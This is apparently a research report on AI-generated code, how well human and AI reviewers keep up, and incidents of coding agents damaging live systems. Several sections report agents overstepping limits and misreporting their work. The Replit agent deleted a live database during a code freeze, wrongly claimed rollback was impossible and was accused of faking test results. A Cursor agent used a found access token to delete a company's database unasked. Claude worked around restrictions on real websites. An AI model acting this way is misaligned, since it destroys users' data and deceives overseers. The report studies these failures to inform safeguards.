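DORA's 2025 survey associated greater use of AI with faster but less stable delivery. DORA concludes that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses, which Splunk's *State of DevOps 2025* calls the report's central thesis. In *AI is an Amplifier* (2026), DORA's Nathen Harvey argues that engineering leaders need to move beyond bottlenecks such as code review to achieve lasting productivity and more stable delivery.

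In both DORA's survey and Faros's records, greater AI use goes with less stability, but DORA and Faros disagree on whether good engineering practices protect against this. Faros found the same decline in quality at companies with strong practices as at others, and argues that surveys record how developers feel and miss what happens after release. Neither source can settle the question, because DORA's survey relies on respondents' own estimates and Faros has no comparison group.

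In a survey by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, 200 technology leaders gave conflicting assessments of AI-generated code. Faros reports that 94% rated it above human code at the point of review, but 78% said that production incidents had increased, and 74% said that at least a quarter of their AI-generated code needed significant rework.

These answers could all be sincere. AI-generated code can look better than a colleague's and still fail more often, or it can fail less often per change while incidents rise because there are many more changes. The survey can't show which is happening. It records what leaders believe, so their rating of code quality should not count as evidence that the code is safe.

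### Evidence from public code

Researchers can study public repositories without a company's permission. A paper by He and colleagues describes several such studies. An earlier one, also led by He, used the same method to study open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor. The projects sped up in the short term, but their code became more complex in the long term. Another study, by Popescu and colleagues, found more churn in code written by agents, meaning that people or agents later delete or rewrite more of it.

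Complexity and churn are warning signs rather than failures. Complex code is harder to change safely, but it may run without trouble for years. Programmers also rewrite code for good reasons, such as a change in users' needs. He and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more difficulty extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. Public repositories seldom record what happened on the live systems that use the code, so researchers can learn little about damage from them.

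### Why the records disagree

A count of reverts misses incidents that a team ends by restarting a server, changing a setting or writing a new fix. AI tools may make writing a new fix almost as quick as reverting, which would lower the number of reverts even if faults became more common. A count of all incidents includes failures that no recent change caused, so it overstates the harm from changes. In Google's records, releases of programs and configuration triggered about two-thirds of outages.

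This cannot explain why Faros found 54% more bugs per developer while Chen and Stratton found no significant change, because both used bug reports. Their results probably differ because of the comparisons they made or the companies they studied. For example, He and colleagues estimated that AI raised developers' output by 42% when they used a single before-and-after adjustment for the date of the company's target, but by only 22% when they compared developers within the same month. Faros did not adjust for calendar time, so changes that would have happened anyway may account for much of the increase it found in bugs and incidents.

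When the number of pull requests grows, a falling share of reverts can also hide harm. In the same study, the estimated number of reverts per developer rose by about 40%, but the number of pull requests rose by about 80%, so the share of reverts fell. The company's customers would notice the number of failures, whatever their share. Across the whole company, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests and a slightly lower share of reverts, which still means more than twice as many reverts.

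Developers may also give AI the safer work. In DORA's *Balancing AI tensions*, software engineers reported the best results from AI on repetitive code that follows predictable patterns. Such code should fail less often whether a person or AI writes it. If people keep the riskiest changes for themselves, AI-written changes will look safer than human ones even when AI writes worse code. By April 2026, this problem was probably smaller at the company with the 2025 target, because about 90% of its pull requests carried the AI label, but the few changes that people still wrote themselves may have been unusual.

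The evidence against a general collapse in quality is therefore fairly good. On bugs, Chen and Stratton's result is more persuasive than the Faros reports because it covers more firms and uses a better comparison. It does not rule out a rise in incidents, which are rarer than bugs and much more damaging. The Faros figures are the only large set of incident records here, and an increase of 14.5% per pull request is easier to believe than one of 242.7%. Even if the failure rate per change stays the same, a company that doubles its number of changes should expect about twice as many failures.

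### The missing link between review and failure

All these studies report how much something rose or fell. None of them gives the share of AI-written changes that caused a failure, so they can adjust a known failure rate but cannot supply one. They also leave out the connection that matters most for unreviewed code:

| Records | Review of changes | Later trouble | Connection between them |
|---|---|---|---|
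| He and colleagues | Human comments, silent approvals and AI reviews | Reverts and bug fixes, but no incidents | Only fixes by the same author in the same collection of code |
| Faros | Merges without any review | Bugs and incidents | None published for individual changes |
| Chen and Stratton | Waiting times, comments and reviewers | Bug reports, but no incidents | None reported for individual changes |

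No published record yet traces individual AI-written changes from review to any failures they later caused. Companies usually store reviews in one system and incidents in another, and somebody has to work out which change caused each incident. Without that link, a company could know that no human read a third of its changes and that its incidents had doubled, but not whether the unread changes caused the increase.

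A company the size of the one He and colleagues studied would have enough changes to test whether unreviewed ones cause more incidents than reviewed ones. If 0.1% of reviewed changes and 0.2% of unreviewed ones caused an incident, a standard calculation shows that detecting the difference reliably would take about 23,500 changes of each kind. The company averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, and about a third had no human review by the end of the study, so it could collect enough within a year. For a fair comparison, the company would have to choose at random which changes a person reviewed. Otherwise, people would keep sending the riskiest changes to reviewers, and review might appear to cause incidents.

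## Whether review keeps up with AI-written changes

At the company that set out to double its output, nearly a third of pull requests ended up unread by any human. Whether a company can avoid this depends largely on how long it takes people to read the code carefully.

### The hours that full reading would take

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, measured the output of 337 regular contributors to public AI projects. The median contributor submitted about 6,300 changed lines in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026. Guidelines for code inspection allow 100 to 200 lines an hour. At 150 lines an hour, with 520 working hours in a quarter, reading everything one such contributor submits would take this long:

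| Kind of reading | Early 2024 | Spring 2026 | Share of one person's time in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 42 hours | 118 hours | 23% |
| Two readers | 83 hours | 236 hours | 45% |
| Full inspection with meetings, at Lucent's rate | 138 hours | 390 hours | 75% |

Having one person read each change carefully is still feasible for the median contributor, at about nine hours a week. With two readers per change, a team whose members review each other's work would spend nearly half its time reading.

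Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at the busiest accounts, 42 that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. In June 2026, the reviewed pull requests from these accounts averaged about 730 changed lines. Reading 300 pull requests of that size would take about 1,460 hours, or nearly three people working full time for a quarter.

These hours are somewhat too high because the line counts include deletions and automatically generated files, which need little reading. But the hours leave out the commands that agents run directly on live systems. Nobody is asked to read those commands because they never become pull requests.

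### Who reads AI-written changes in public projects

Bodkin and colleagues counted a merged pull request as reviewed if a person other than the author left a formal review within eight weeks, so a silent approval was enough. They also counted the comments that reviewers attached to particular lines:

| Pull requests | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
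|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace of AI use | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Traces of AI use | None found | 71% | None found | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The gap between the first two rows in 2026 may be due more to differences between the projects than to AI. When the researchers weighted projects by their number of contributors instead of their number of pull requests, people reviewed 78% of both kinds of pull request.

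High-volume accounts explain the whole rise in unreviewed pull requests. Across all three groups, the share of merged pull requests that no other person reviewed rose from 24% in early 2024 to 32% in the second quarter of 2026. Without the high-volume accounts, it was 23% in both periods. Those accounts merged 5% of the pull requests in the first period and 15% in the second. The researchers did not check how much of those accounts' work AI had written.

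The drop in comments per 1,000 lines comes mostly from larger changes, but reviewers also write about a quarter fewer comments per pull request. The monthly counts work out to about 1.45 comments per reviewed pull request in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, with or without traces of AI. Over the same period, the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 changed lines to 600, or 770 where there were traces of AI. If reviewers still found faults at the old rate per line, the number of comments should have grown with the changes. Some of the missing comments may be trivial ones that AI reviewers now make first.

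*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found far less human review than Bodkin did. Of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular GitHub projects, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had comments only from AI, and 16% had at least one comment from a person. The study counted approvals without comments as no review and included unmerged pull requests, which would account for much of the difference.

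Most of that apparent neglect of AI authors also disappears when the comparison is limited to projects with pull requests from both agents and humans. In those projects, people commented on 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of humans'. But about 26% of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human work. Counting comments therefore overstates how much evaluation agents' work receives.

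### Where the findings on human review conflict

A study of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and others, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' pull requests attract less discussion, even per changed line, and merge several times faster. Both results could be true, because a study of conversations leaves out changes that nobody discussed. Reviewers may approve many AI-written changes with little or no discussion and argue over a few at length.

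Studies also disagree about the trend over time. Agarwal and colleagues found that over half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but that the share had fallen close to the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. They contrast this with a study by Yu and others, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if projects introduced review for agents' work while each reviewer grew less careful.

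Agarwal and colleagues warn that their result can reverse depending on how they classify the developer who gave the agent the task. That developer was the only person to examine 40% of agents' pull requests. People review agents' work more often than human work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author.

Here, an agent's code counts as reviewed if a developer has read it. But the person who requested the code is probably a weak reviewer of it, much as most of the students in the wall experiment could not correct their own spreadsheets.

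### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written changes than with human ones. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. About 65% initially trusted AI-written changes less than human ones, and 61% wanted more evidence before approving them. If they ran out of time while still unsure about part of a change, 44% said they would usually block it if AI had written it, compared with 19% if a human had.

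Respondents also relied less on tests. For AI-written changes, 55% said working through critical cases themselves was what usually convinced them to approve, compared with 29% for human changes. The hours in the first table are based on this slow kind of reading.

An experiment described in the paper gives reason to doubt that people act on these standards. Singh and others asked 385 developers whether to accept revisions to code, some of them wrong, and labelled the revisions as written by a human or an AI. The label had no clear effect on what the developers accepted, but they accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was more complex. The experiment recorded decisions, whereas survey respondents describe how they review when they have enough time. The revisions were short, though, and a label may matter more for a whole pull request.

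### How many faults AI reviewers catch

Many companies have responded to the shortage of readers by adding AI reviewers. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on 90 agent-written fixes to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Every fix had passed the ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The models could read the project, run commands and write tests. The researchers varied the "effort" setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers:

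| Model | Effort | Wrong fixes accepted | Correct fixes rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 of 55 (67%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 of 55 (45%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | 12 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 of 55 (65%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 of 55 (49%) | 3 of 35 (9%) | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 of 55 (78%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | 0.2 cents |
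| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 of 55 (51%) | 4 of 35 (11%) | 0.8 cents |

At high effort, all three models caught about half of the wrong fixes and rejected few correct ones. That is close to what one careful human reader achieves, and each model review takes about a minute and costs a few cents. If 17% of incoming fixes are wrong, as Shen and colleagues estimate for Django, about 9% of the fixes that Opus accepts at high effort would still be wrong.

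However, at low effort, Opus accepted 18 fixes without any reasoning before its answer, and six of them were wrong. When the researchers repeated 20 of Opus's reviews at high effort, it gave the same verdict every time. Three independent runs would together miss only about 9% of the wrong fixes, but with verdicts this consistent, three runs would miss almost as many as one.

The definition of "wrong" is also open to argument. The researchers had a model check each of the 55 cases, and in 32 it judged that the tested behaviour was not requested in the original bug report, so accepting some of those fixes may have been reasonable. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which builds a tool that puts every change through AI review, so they had no obvious motive to find that an AI reviewer accepts nearly half of the wrong fixes.

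Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found much worse performance from AI reviewers. They asked ten models to each judge 2,180 pieces of agent-written work, half of them wrong. Each wrong piece was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The four Claude models, two versions of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong work. GPT-6 Astra and two related OpenAI models were stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct work. For every model, the rejection rate was at most 15 percentage points higher for wrong work than for correct work. In Shen's test, the difference for Opus at high effort was 49 points.

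The choice of test cases probably explains much of this gap. Cuadron and Gupta used mistakes that agents had already failed to notice and compared them with correct answers to the same request, so a reviewer could not do well by spotting which requests were difficult. Shen's fixes were all to Django, a famous project, and Opus could often reproduce the official fix from the bug report alone. An unfamiliar private system may be closer to Cuadron and Gupta's conditions, so counting on an AI reviewer to catch half of the faults there would be unwise.

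A third test, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), used 174 pull requests that open-source projects had merged with defects that people found only later. The best systems pointed to the known defect in about a third of them, and in nearly half of the most serious cases. The models were a generation or more old, so current ones may do better. But the benchmark left out defects that a reader could not have recognised from the code, which makes the task easier than ordinary review.

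### Noise, and what people do with it

In the same test, Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8% of the known defects, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. A team that judged the tool by its comments could therefore overestimate how many defects it catches.

Developers ignore most AI review comments. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, cite an analysis in which developers acted on 60% of human comments but between 0.9% and 19.2% of AI comments, depending on the tool. They also found that projects merged 45% of pull requests that only AI had commented on, compared with 68% of those that only people had. They attribute the difference to noisy comments. Another possible reason is that maintainers don't comment on changes they don't intend to use.

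False alarms matter more when an agent acts on them automatically. Cuadron and Gupta tested this by telling agents that some of their correct work had failed. Rejecting a tenth of the correct work did little harm, but rejecting half of it cancelled most of the benefit of catching real mistakes. The strict reviewers in their experiment rejected about half of the correct work.

AI reviewers have improved since last year's spreadsheet tests, but those tests show that whether a model catches an error depends heavily on the kind of error. Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, gave 20 models a simple profit-and-loss sheet with 12 planted errors. The models found between 2 and 12 of them, with an average of eight. Many missed a price of 50 that should have been 500. In a second test, with four errors in more abstract formulas, no model found the two in which a formula returned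 the wrong variable.

### Whether a model misses its own faults

An AI reviewer is often the same model that wrote the code, or a closely related one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models preferred their own output and gave less accurate answers after being asked to correct themselves without outside information.

*Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested how well models review their own code changes. Models updated old programs, and the researchers found 262 updates that changed what the program did. They then asked the model that wrote each one whether the update had preserved the program's behaviour. The models approved 32% of these faulty updates.

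That average combines five models that approved almost none of their own errors with five that approved between 20% and 100% of theirs. A model's skill at the task did not predict what share of its errors it approved. One model changed the program's behaviour in 65% of its updates but caught every case, while another did so in 42% and caught none. A company would have to test its own model to know which group it falls into, and the test would need to include correct updates, because a model that rejects everything also approves no errors.

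A different model might not have caught the other 32%. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, reviewers did little better than chance even though nearly all the reviews were of other models' work.

### Tests that AI writes

An agent can write hundreds of tests, and running them takes no human reading time. But an agent that misinterprets a request will write tests based on the same misinterpretation.

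Cuadron and Gupta gave agents 20 requests in a row on the same project, each in a new conversation. The agents could write and run tests, and decided when to submit their work. Hidden tests based on those of the project's real developers then checked the result. According to the paper, the agents' own tests "barely lower the chance of a miss".

Undetected mistakes also made later work worse. The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the 20-request chains worked at the end. A request that began from broken code failed about twice as often as one that began from working code. Nearly every model failed most often by breaking something the request had not mentioned. Keeping old tests and running all of them after every change would catch some of these faults.

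Tests find more errors when their writers have more information. Shen and colleagues used SWE-ABS, a set of stricter tests written partly by a language model. By their count, these tests rejected 2,682 of 14,446 agent-written fixes (19%) that had passed the ordinary tests. But the test writers had the correct fix to work from, which nobody has for a new change. Shen and colleagues also rechecked 60 fixes that had failed the stricter tests and judged eight to be correct. Most of those eight had failed because the test required a detail that nobody had asked for.

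### Rules for configuration and commands

A written rule can block a dangerous change before it runs, however many changes there are. A rule against running Prisma's command when the scratch database had the same address as the live one would have saved both the website wiped in July 2026 and the Railway customer's database. Judging by Yin and colleagues' study of configuration errors, rules could catch about a quarter to a half of such errors.

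People still have to write the rules, and they can only write rules for dangers they have thought of. In Jouini's tests of Terraform files, an AI system that could see the rules broke far fewer of them. Rules are therefore useful both as instructions and as a check. Both benefits are lost if the agent can edit the rules or bypass the check, so the check has to run where the agent can't change it.

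### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can show that code works on every possible input, not just the ones somebody tested. A small, trusted program can check the proof, so nobody has to read the code. Until recently, writing such proofs took too much work for most software. The proofs for the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic described a project with its partner Theorem in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Claude wrote checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found in them. For a library for RISC-V chips, the proof shows that no input up to a fixed size can cause a memory error that crashes the test programs built from the library, when they run as a single thread.

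That is a much narrower statement than "the library is correct". The proof does not cover larger inputs, multiple threads, or wrong answers that involve no memory error. People still have to read the statement the proof establishes and decide whether it is the one they need, but it is usually far shorter than the code, so they have much less to read.

Proofs suit code that many programs share and that changes slowly. They suit a one-off database command much less well, because its safety depends on facts about the live system. Prisma's command did what its designers intended, so proving that it worked as designed would not have saved the 22 tables. The proof would also have had to account for the address belonging to the live database.

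### Which checks keep up

Reviewing a random sample can save people many hours of reading, but it is only effective against repeated faults. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 scripts of 50 lines each, and 1% are faulty. Reading them all would take about 3,300 hours, while reading 200 at random would take 67. A reviewer who catches half the faults would find one on average in that sample, with a 63% chance of finding at least one.

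Discovering one of the 100 faults removes 1% of them if they are unrelated, but may be enough to fix every script if they all come from the same bad habit. The reader must still notice the fault in time, and a type of fault that is hard for one reader to see will be hard to see in every copy.

A company can instead decide by risk which changes people review. They read the ones that could delete data or that nobody can undo, and software checks the rest. This depends on sorting the changes correctly. The agent's Prisma command, for example, was meant only to work out what had changed, so a simple sorting rule might have classed it as safe.

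| Does it keep up? | Practice | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Rules that block dangerous commands and settings | They cover only known dangers |
| Yes | Running all existing tests | They miss whatever nobody thought to test |
| Yes, but unreliable | AI reviewers | They caught half of the wrong fixes in one test and barely beat chance in another |
| Yes, but weak | Tests by the agent that wrote the code | They repeat its misunderstandings |
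| Yes, for shared code | Machine-checked proofs | They cover only the stated property |
| Yes, if a change can start small | Staged release | The first machines still get the fault |
| By sampling | One person reads a random selection | It catches repeated faults, few isolated ones |
| By risk | One or two people read the changes that could do most harm | Somebody has to identify those changes |
| No | One or more people read every line | It takes 23% of a colleague's time per median contributor, and far more for the busiest accounts |
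| No | Team inspection | It takes about 22 person-hours per 1,000 lines |

Silent approval also keeps up with any volume, but only because a reviewer can approve a change without reading it.

### Keeping human readers or giving them up

The case against relying on human reviewers rests mainly on how they work in practice. People write fewer comments on longer changes, find perhaps half of the faults when they read carefully, and accept more wrong code when it is complicated. At 150 lines an hour, the average reviewed pull request with traces of AI use would take five hours, and few reviewers can spend that long. A nominal human check may even do harm if a company drops a test or a backup because of it. A model caught about as many wrong fixes to Django as a careful person might, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

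One reason to keep human reviewers is that they and AI models miss different faults. Models often repeat each other's mistakes, and running the same model a second time adds almost nothing. In Pereira's test, the best AI systems found a third of the defects, all of which the projects' maintainers had missed. If a person finds half of the faults and an AI reviewer finds a third of the remainder, together they find about 67%, much of which would be lost without the person.

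People also know things that are not in the code, such as which database holds the customers' records. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, agents completed 51% of chains successfully. When they were told after each failure only that the work was wrong, and were given one more try, they completed 59%. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened. The models could not reliably detect their own failures, but a person often can by running the result on a safe copy, without reading any code.

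The evidence favours keeping human reviewers but changing what they check. For most changes, their time is better spent checking what the code did in a test environment than reading the code itself. For a command that could destroy data, such as the one Alexey Grigorev approved, the most useful thing to read is the list of what it will delete or replace.

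## Public reports of damage

News stories, company statements and users' complaints can describe in detail how a fault in operational code caused damage. However, they are no basis for estimating how often this happens, because nobody reports the runs that went well and some of the damage never becomes public.

### Spreadsheet losses since 1995

For two decades the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group has kept a public list of spreadsheet disasters, known as "horror stories". Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, cleaned up this list and added cases from mid-2024 to 2026. They started with 129 entries, set aside duplicates, unconfirmed cases and a Babylonian clay tablet, and kept 121 incidents. (They write that they set aside ten entries, which would leave 119, but the incidents in their categories do add up to 121.)

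ChatGPT suggested some broad groups, and the researchers then went through the cases by hand and refined the groups into 12 categories. They put each incident in only one category, even if several things had gone wrong:

| What went wrong | 1995–2009 | 2010–2014 | 2015–2019 | 2020–2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula or logic | 2 | 14 | 11 | 8 | 35 |
| Wrong data entered | 3 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 19 |
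| Mistake in moving, copying or sorting data | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 17 |
| Sensitive data hidden in a shared file | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Everything else | 6 | 11 | 7 | 14 | 38 |
| All incidents | 16 | 36 | 27 | 42 | 121 |

The first three rows, which cover ordinary spreadsheet work, account for 71 of the 121 incidents (59%). Auditors find the same kinds of mistakes in most large business spreadsheets, but almost none of these mistakes make the news. The share of ordinary mistakes fell from two-thirds in the 2010s to just under half since 2020. This doesn't show that people now make fewer of them, because the researchers searched for the newest cases themselves and the older ones came from the existing list, so the periods are not directly comparable.

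An ordinary mistake cost Norway's sovereign wealth fund about $92 million, a loss it announced in January 2024. Somebody had entered one wrong date when calculating the benchmark the fund had to use. The loss was only about 0.006% of the fund's roughly $1.5 trillion in assets.

At JPMorgan in 2012, a spreadsheet model of trading risk divided by the sum of some numbers instead of their average. With two numbers, this error halves the result, so the model understated the risk of the bank's trades. JPMorgan's own inquiry found that staff had approved the model under pressure, maintained it by copying and pasting, and had too few resources for the work.

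### Why some mistakes cost more than others

Thorne and Collins conclude that the harm depended mainly on what the spreadsheet controlled and rarely on the size of the mistake. In 2018 an arithmetic error of £5.2 million contributed to the collapse of Conviviality, an already fragile British drinks company. A similar error in Snyder County, Pennsylvania, turned out well in 2015, when officials discovered about $330,000 in unexpected revenue.

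The damage also depended on whether anyone could undo the error. In 2003 a trader at the energy company TransAlta misaligned a column of bids while cutting and pasting. The bids were binding, and the company lost $24 million. In 2026 a shifted row in an Excel file caused Sutter County, California, to receive an extra $80 million in education money, but the county noticed and returned it.

The researchers did not test their conclusion statistically, and their collection is poorly suited to testing it. It contains mostly serious failures, so it cannot show how often a small mistake in an important spreadsheet did no harm. The conclusion is still plausible, and it is consistent with the loss of the two databases that the same Prisma command wiped.

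### Replit's agent and the code freeze

The best-known case of an AI agent damaging a live system happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had spent nine days building a web application with an agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still ran commands that deleted the application's live database, which held records on business executives.

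No safeguard separated development from live data, so the agent did its development work in the same database that the live application used. The code freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still delete data.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns the database to an earlier state, would not work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. *Fast Company*, in an extract reprinted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit with the recovery. According to NDTV, Lemkin also accused the agent of hiding bugs with fake data and false test results.

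Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan.

### Two deletions in early 2026

Alexey Grigorev's course platform went down in February 2026 after an AI agent ran Terraform's "destroy" command. Grigorev had asked for help moving a different website to Amazon's cloud. The agent had advised keeping the two projects separate, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

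The command deleted two and a half years of students' work and, unexpectedly, the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff restored the database from a copy that Grigorev could not see. One table held 1.9 million rows. Grigorev accepts the blame in the account published by alexeyondata. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not control, tests them by restoring one every day, and runs every destructive command by hand.

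In April 2026 PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database in nine seconds. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted it with a single request to the hosting company Railway. Nobody had asked for a deletion. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated and found an access token, which works like a password for programs, on the user's computer.

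Abdelwahab identifies three weaknesses that made the deletion possible or made it worse:

1. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its sign-up steps did not make the choice clear.
2. Railway's website held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but requests from programs took effect immediately.
3. The request also affected the backups, which then appeared to be unavailable.

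The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full.

Crane blamed both the agent and Railway. Abdelwahab wrote that the agent had skipped protections Railway had built, and used the same post to promote Railway's own agent. But Railway changed its system so that customers can undo any deletion within 48 hours, which suggests it accepted some of the blame. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic appeared to have commented.

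The agent also produced a "written confession" listing the safety rules it had broken. The confession shows that a model can repeat a rule after breaking it, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a model can write a plausible explanation for almost anything.

### Disputes over the cause

Amazon and the press disagreed about AI's role in a series of outages in early 2026. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that an internal Amazon document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that the reference was removed before a staff meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one incident had involved AI, and that AI had not caused it. According to the *Financial Times*, an outage in December 2025 followed changes that engineers had let Amazon's Kiro coding tool make. Amazon called that outage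 "user error".

Both descriptions of the December outage could be true. An engineer who gives an agent too much access has made an error, and the agent may have made another. A company that sells AI tools has a reason to emphasise the engineer's error, while a newspaper may find the agent's more newsworthy.

Public reports sometimes blame an agent for damage it didn't cause. In October 2026 Landymore, in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, covered reports that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality series. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error, according to Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They checked 253 records of agent incidents against the most detailed sources they could find. They corrected 76 of the records, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name, and two conflicted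 with their sources. Some of the mistakes may have come from the AI systems that first collected the reports.

The outages of November 2026 show why AI should not be blamed too quickly. Within about a week, flights were grounded across the United States, emails failed to arrive, and several large banks and the National Security Agency had technical failures. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were connected.

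AI was indirectly linked to the NSA and bank outages, because AI models had been finding security flaws faster than companies could safely repair them. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team said that badly applied repairs had played a part in the outages. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work on such repairs alongside 3,000 of its own staff. One security specialist said that teams did not always have time to test every update fully.

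None of this shows that AI wrote or applied the repairs. The outages are better evidence of the risk of rushing changes to live systems, whether a person or an AI writes them.

### Collections of agent incidents

Researchers have begun to collect agent incidents systematically, but each team counts something different:

| Collection | Where the cases came from | Total | Most relevant count |
|---|---|---|---|
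| Wang and colleagues | Web searches for incidents first reported from January 2025 to October 2026 | 253 incidents | 62 caused real harm with no attacker |
| Kumar and colleagues | Public sources from 2022 to September 2026 | 487 records | 87 caused real harm with no attacker |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 16,586 posts on 13 AI projects' GitHub pages for reporting problems | 547 failures | 170 involved data loss |

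Wang and colleagues found 72 incidents with real-world harm, and attackers were involved in only ten of them. Data loss was the most common harm, occurring in 32 of the 72. The number of incidents without an attacker, including those from companies' own tests, rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. More people were using agents by then and more journalists were writing about them, so the increase does not show that agents had become more dangerous.

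*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 harmful failures, including some by robots and other physical machines. Counting only generative AI systems that took the action themselves reduces the number to 34. The researchers work for a company that sells security products for agents, but they are careful about what their records can show. When they left out the ten largest sources from their main group of records, the share with real harm rose from 24% to 40%, so the percentage depends too heavily on who publishes to be a measure of risk.

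In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) identified 547 failures in user complaints, which include many failures too small for the news. They classed 134 as destructive operations, such as deleting files without permission, and rated 326 of the 547 as high or critical in severity. More than 65% happened while agents were fixing bugs or setting up systems. The 547 failures make up 3.3% of the complaint posts, not 3.3% of the jobs that agents carried out.

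Overwriting files may be slightly more common than deleting them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 incidents and security weaknesses involving files. Of these, 44% involved overwriting files or damaging their contents, and 39% involved deletion. The harm reached beyond the project's own files in 42% of cases.

Some incidents come to light only when an AI company searches its own records. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. A company with such records could also count the runs in which nothing went wrong and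 calculate how often incidents occur, which outsiders cannot do.

### Rebuilding the incidents

Even a well-documented report may blame the wrong thing. If several agents with excessive permissions delete databases, the permissions look like the cause, but thousands of other agents may have the same permissions and do no harm. Wang and colleagues tested the reported causes by rebuilding 96 incidents on computers with no connection to real services:

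1. AI systems wrote down what the report claimed: the agent's task, its surroundings, the hazard, the harmful action and the result.
2. They built one version with the hazard and at least one without it. For the Replit case, the program's tests used the live database in one version and a temporary database in the other.
3. Five AI models each attempted the task three times in every version, and more often for some well-known cases.
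4. An ordinary program checked the final state of the files and data, because agents sometimes misreport what they have done.

The effect of the hazard is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it)

Across the five models, 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard caused harm, compared with at most 1% of runs without it. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 runs with the hazard (18%) and in 1 of 549 without it (0.2%). In the rebuilt Replit case, the models wiped the live records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 runs with the temporary one.

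The most common causes in the 72 real-world cases also led to harm in the rebuilt ones:

| Cause | Real-world incidents | Harm rate of the five models in rebuilt cases |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted on the wrong file, database or other target | 23 | 17% to 21% |
| Nothing limited a high-impact action or required confirmation | 21 | 29% to 44% |
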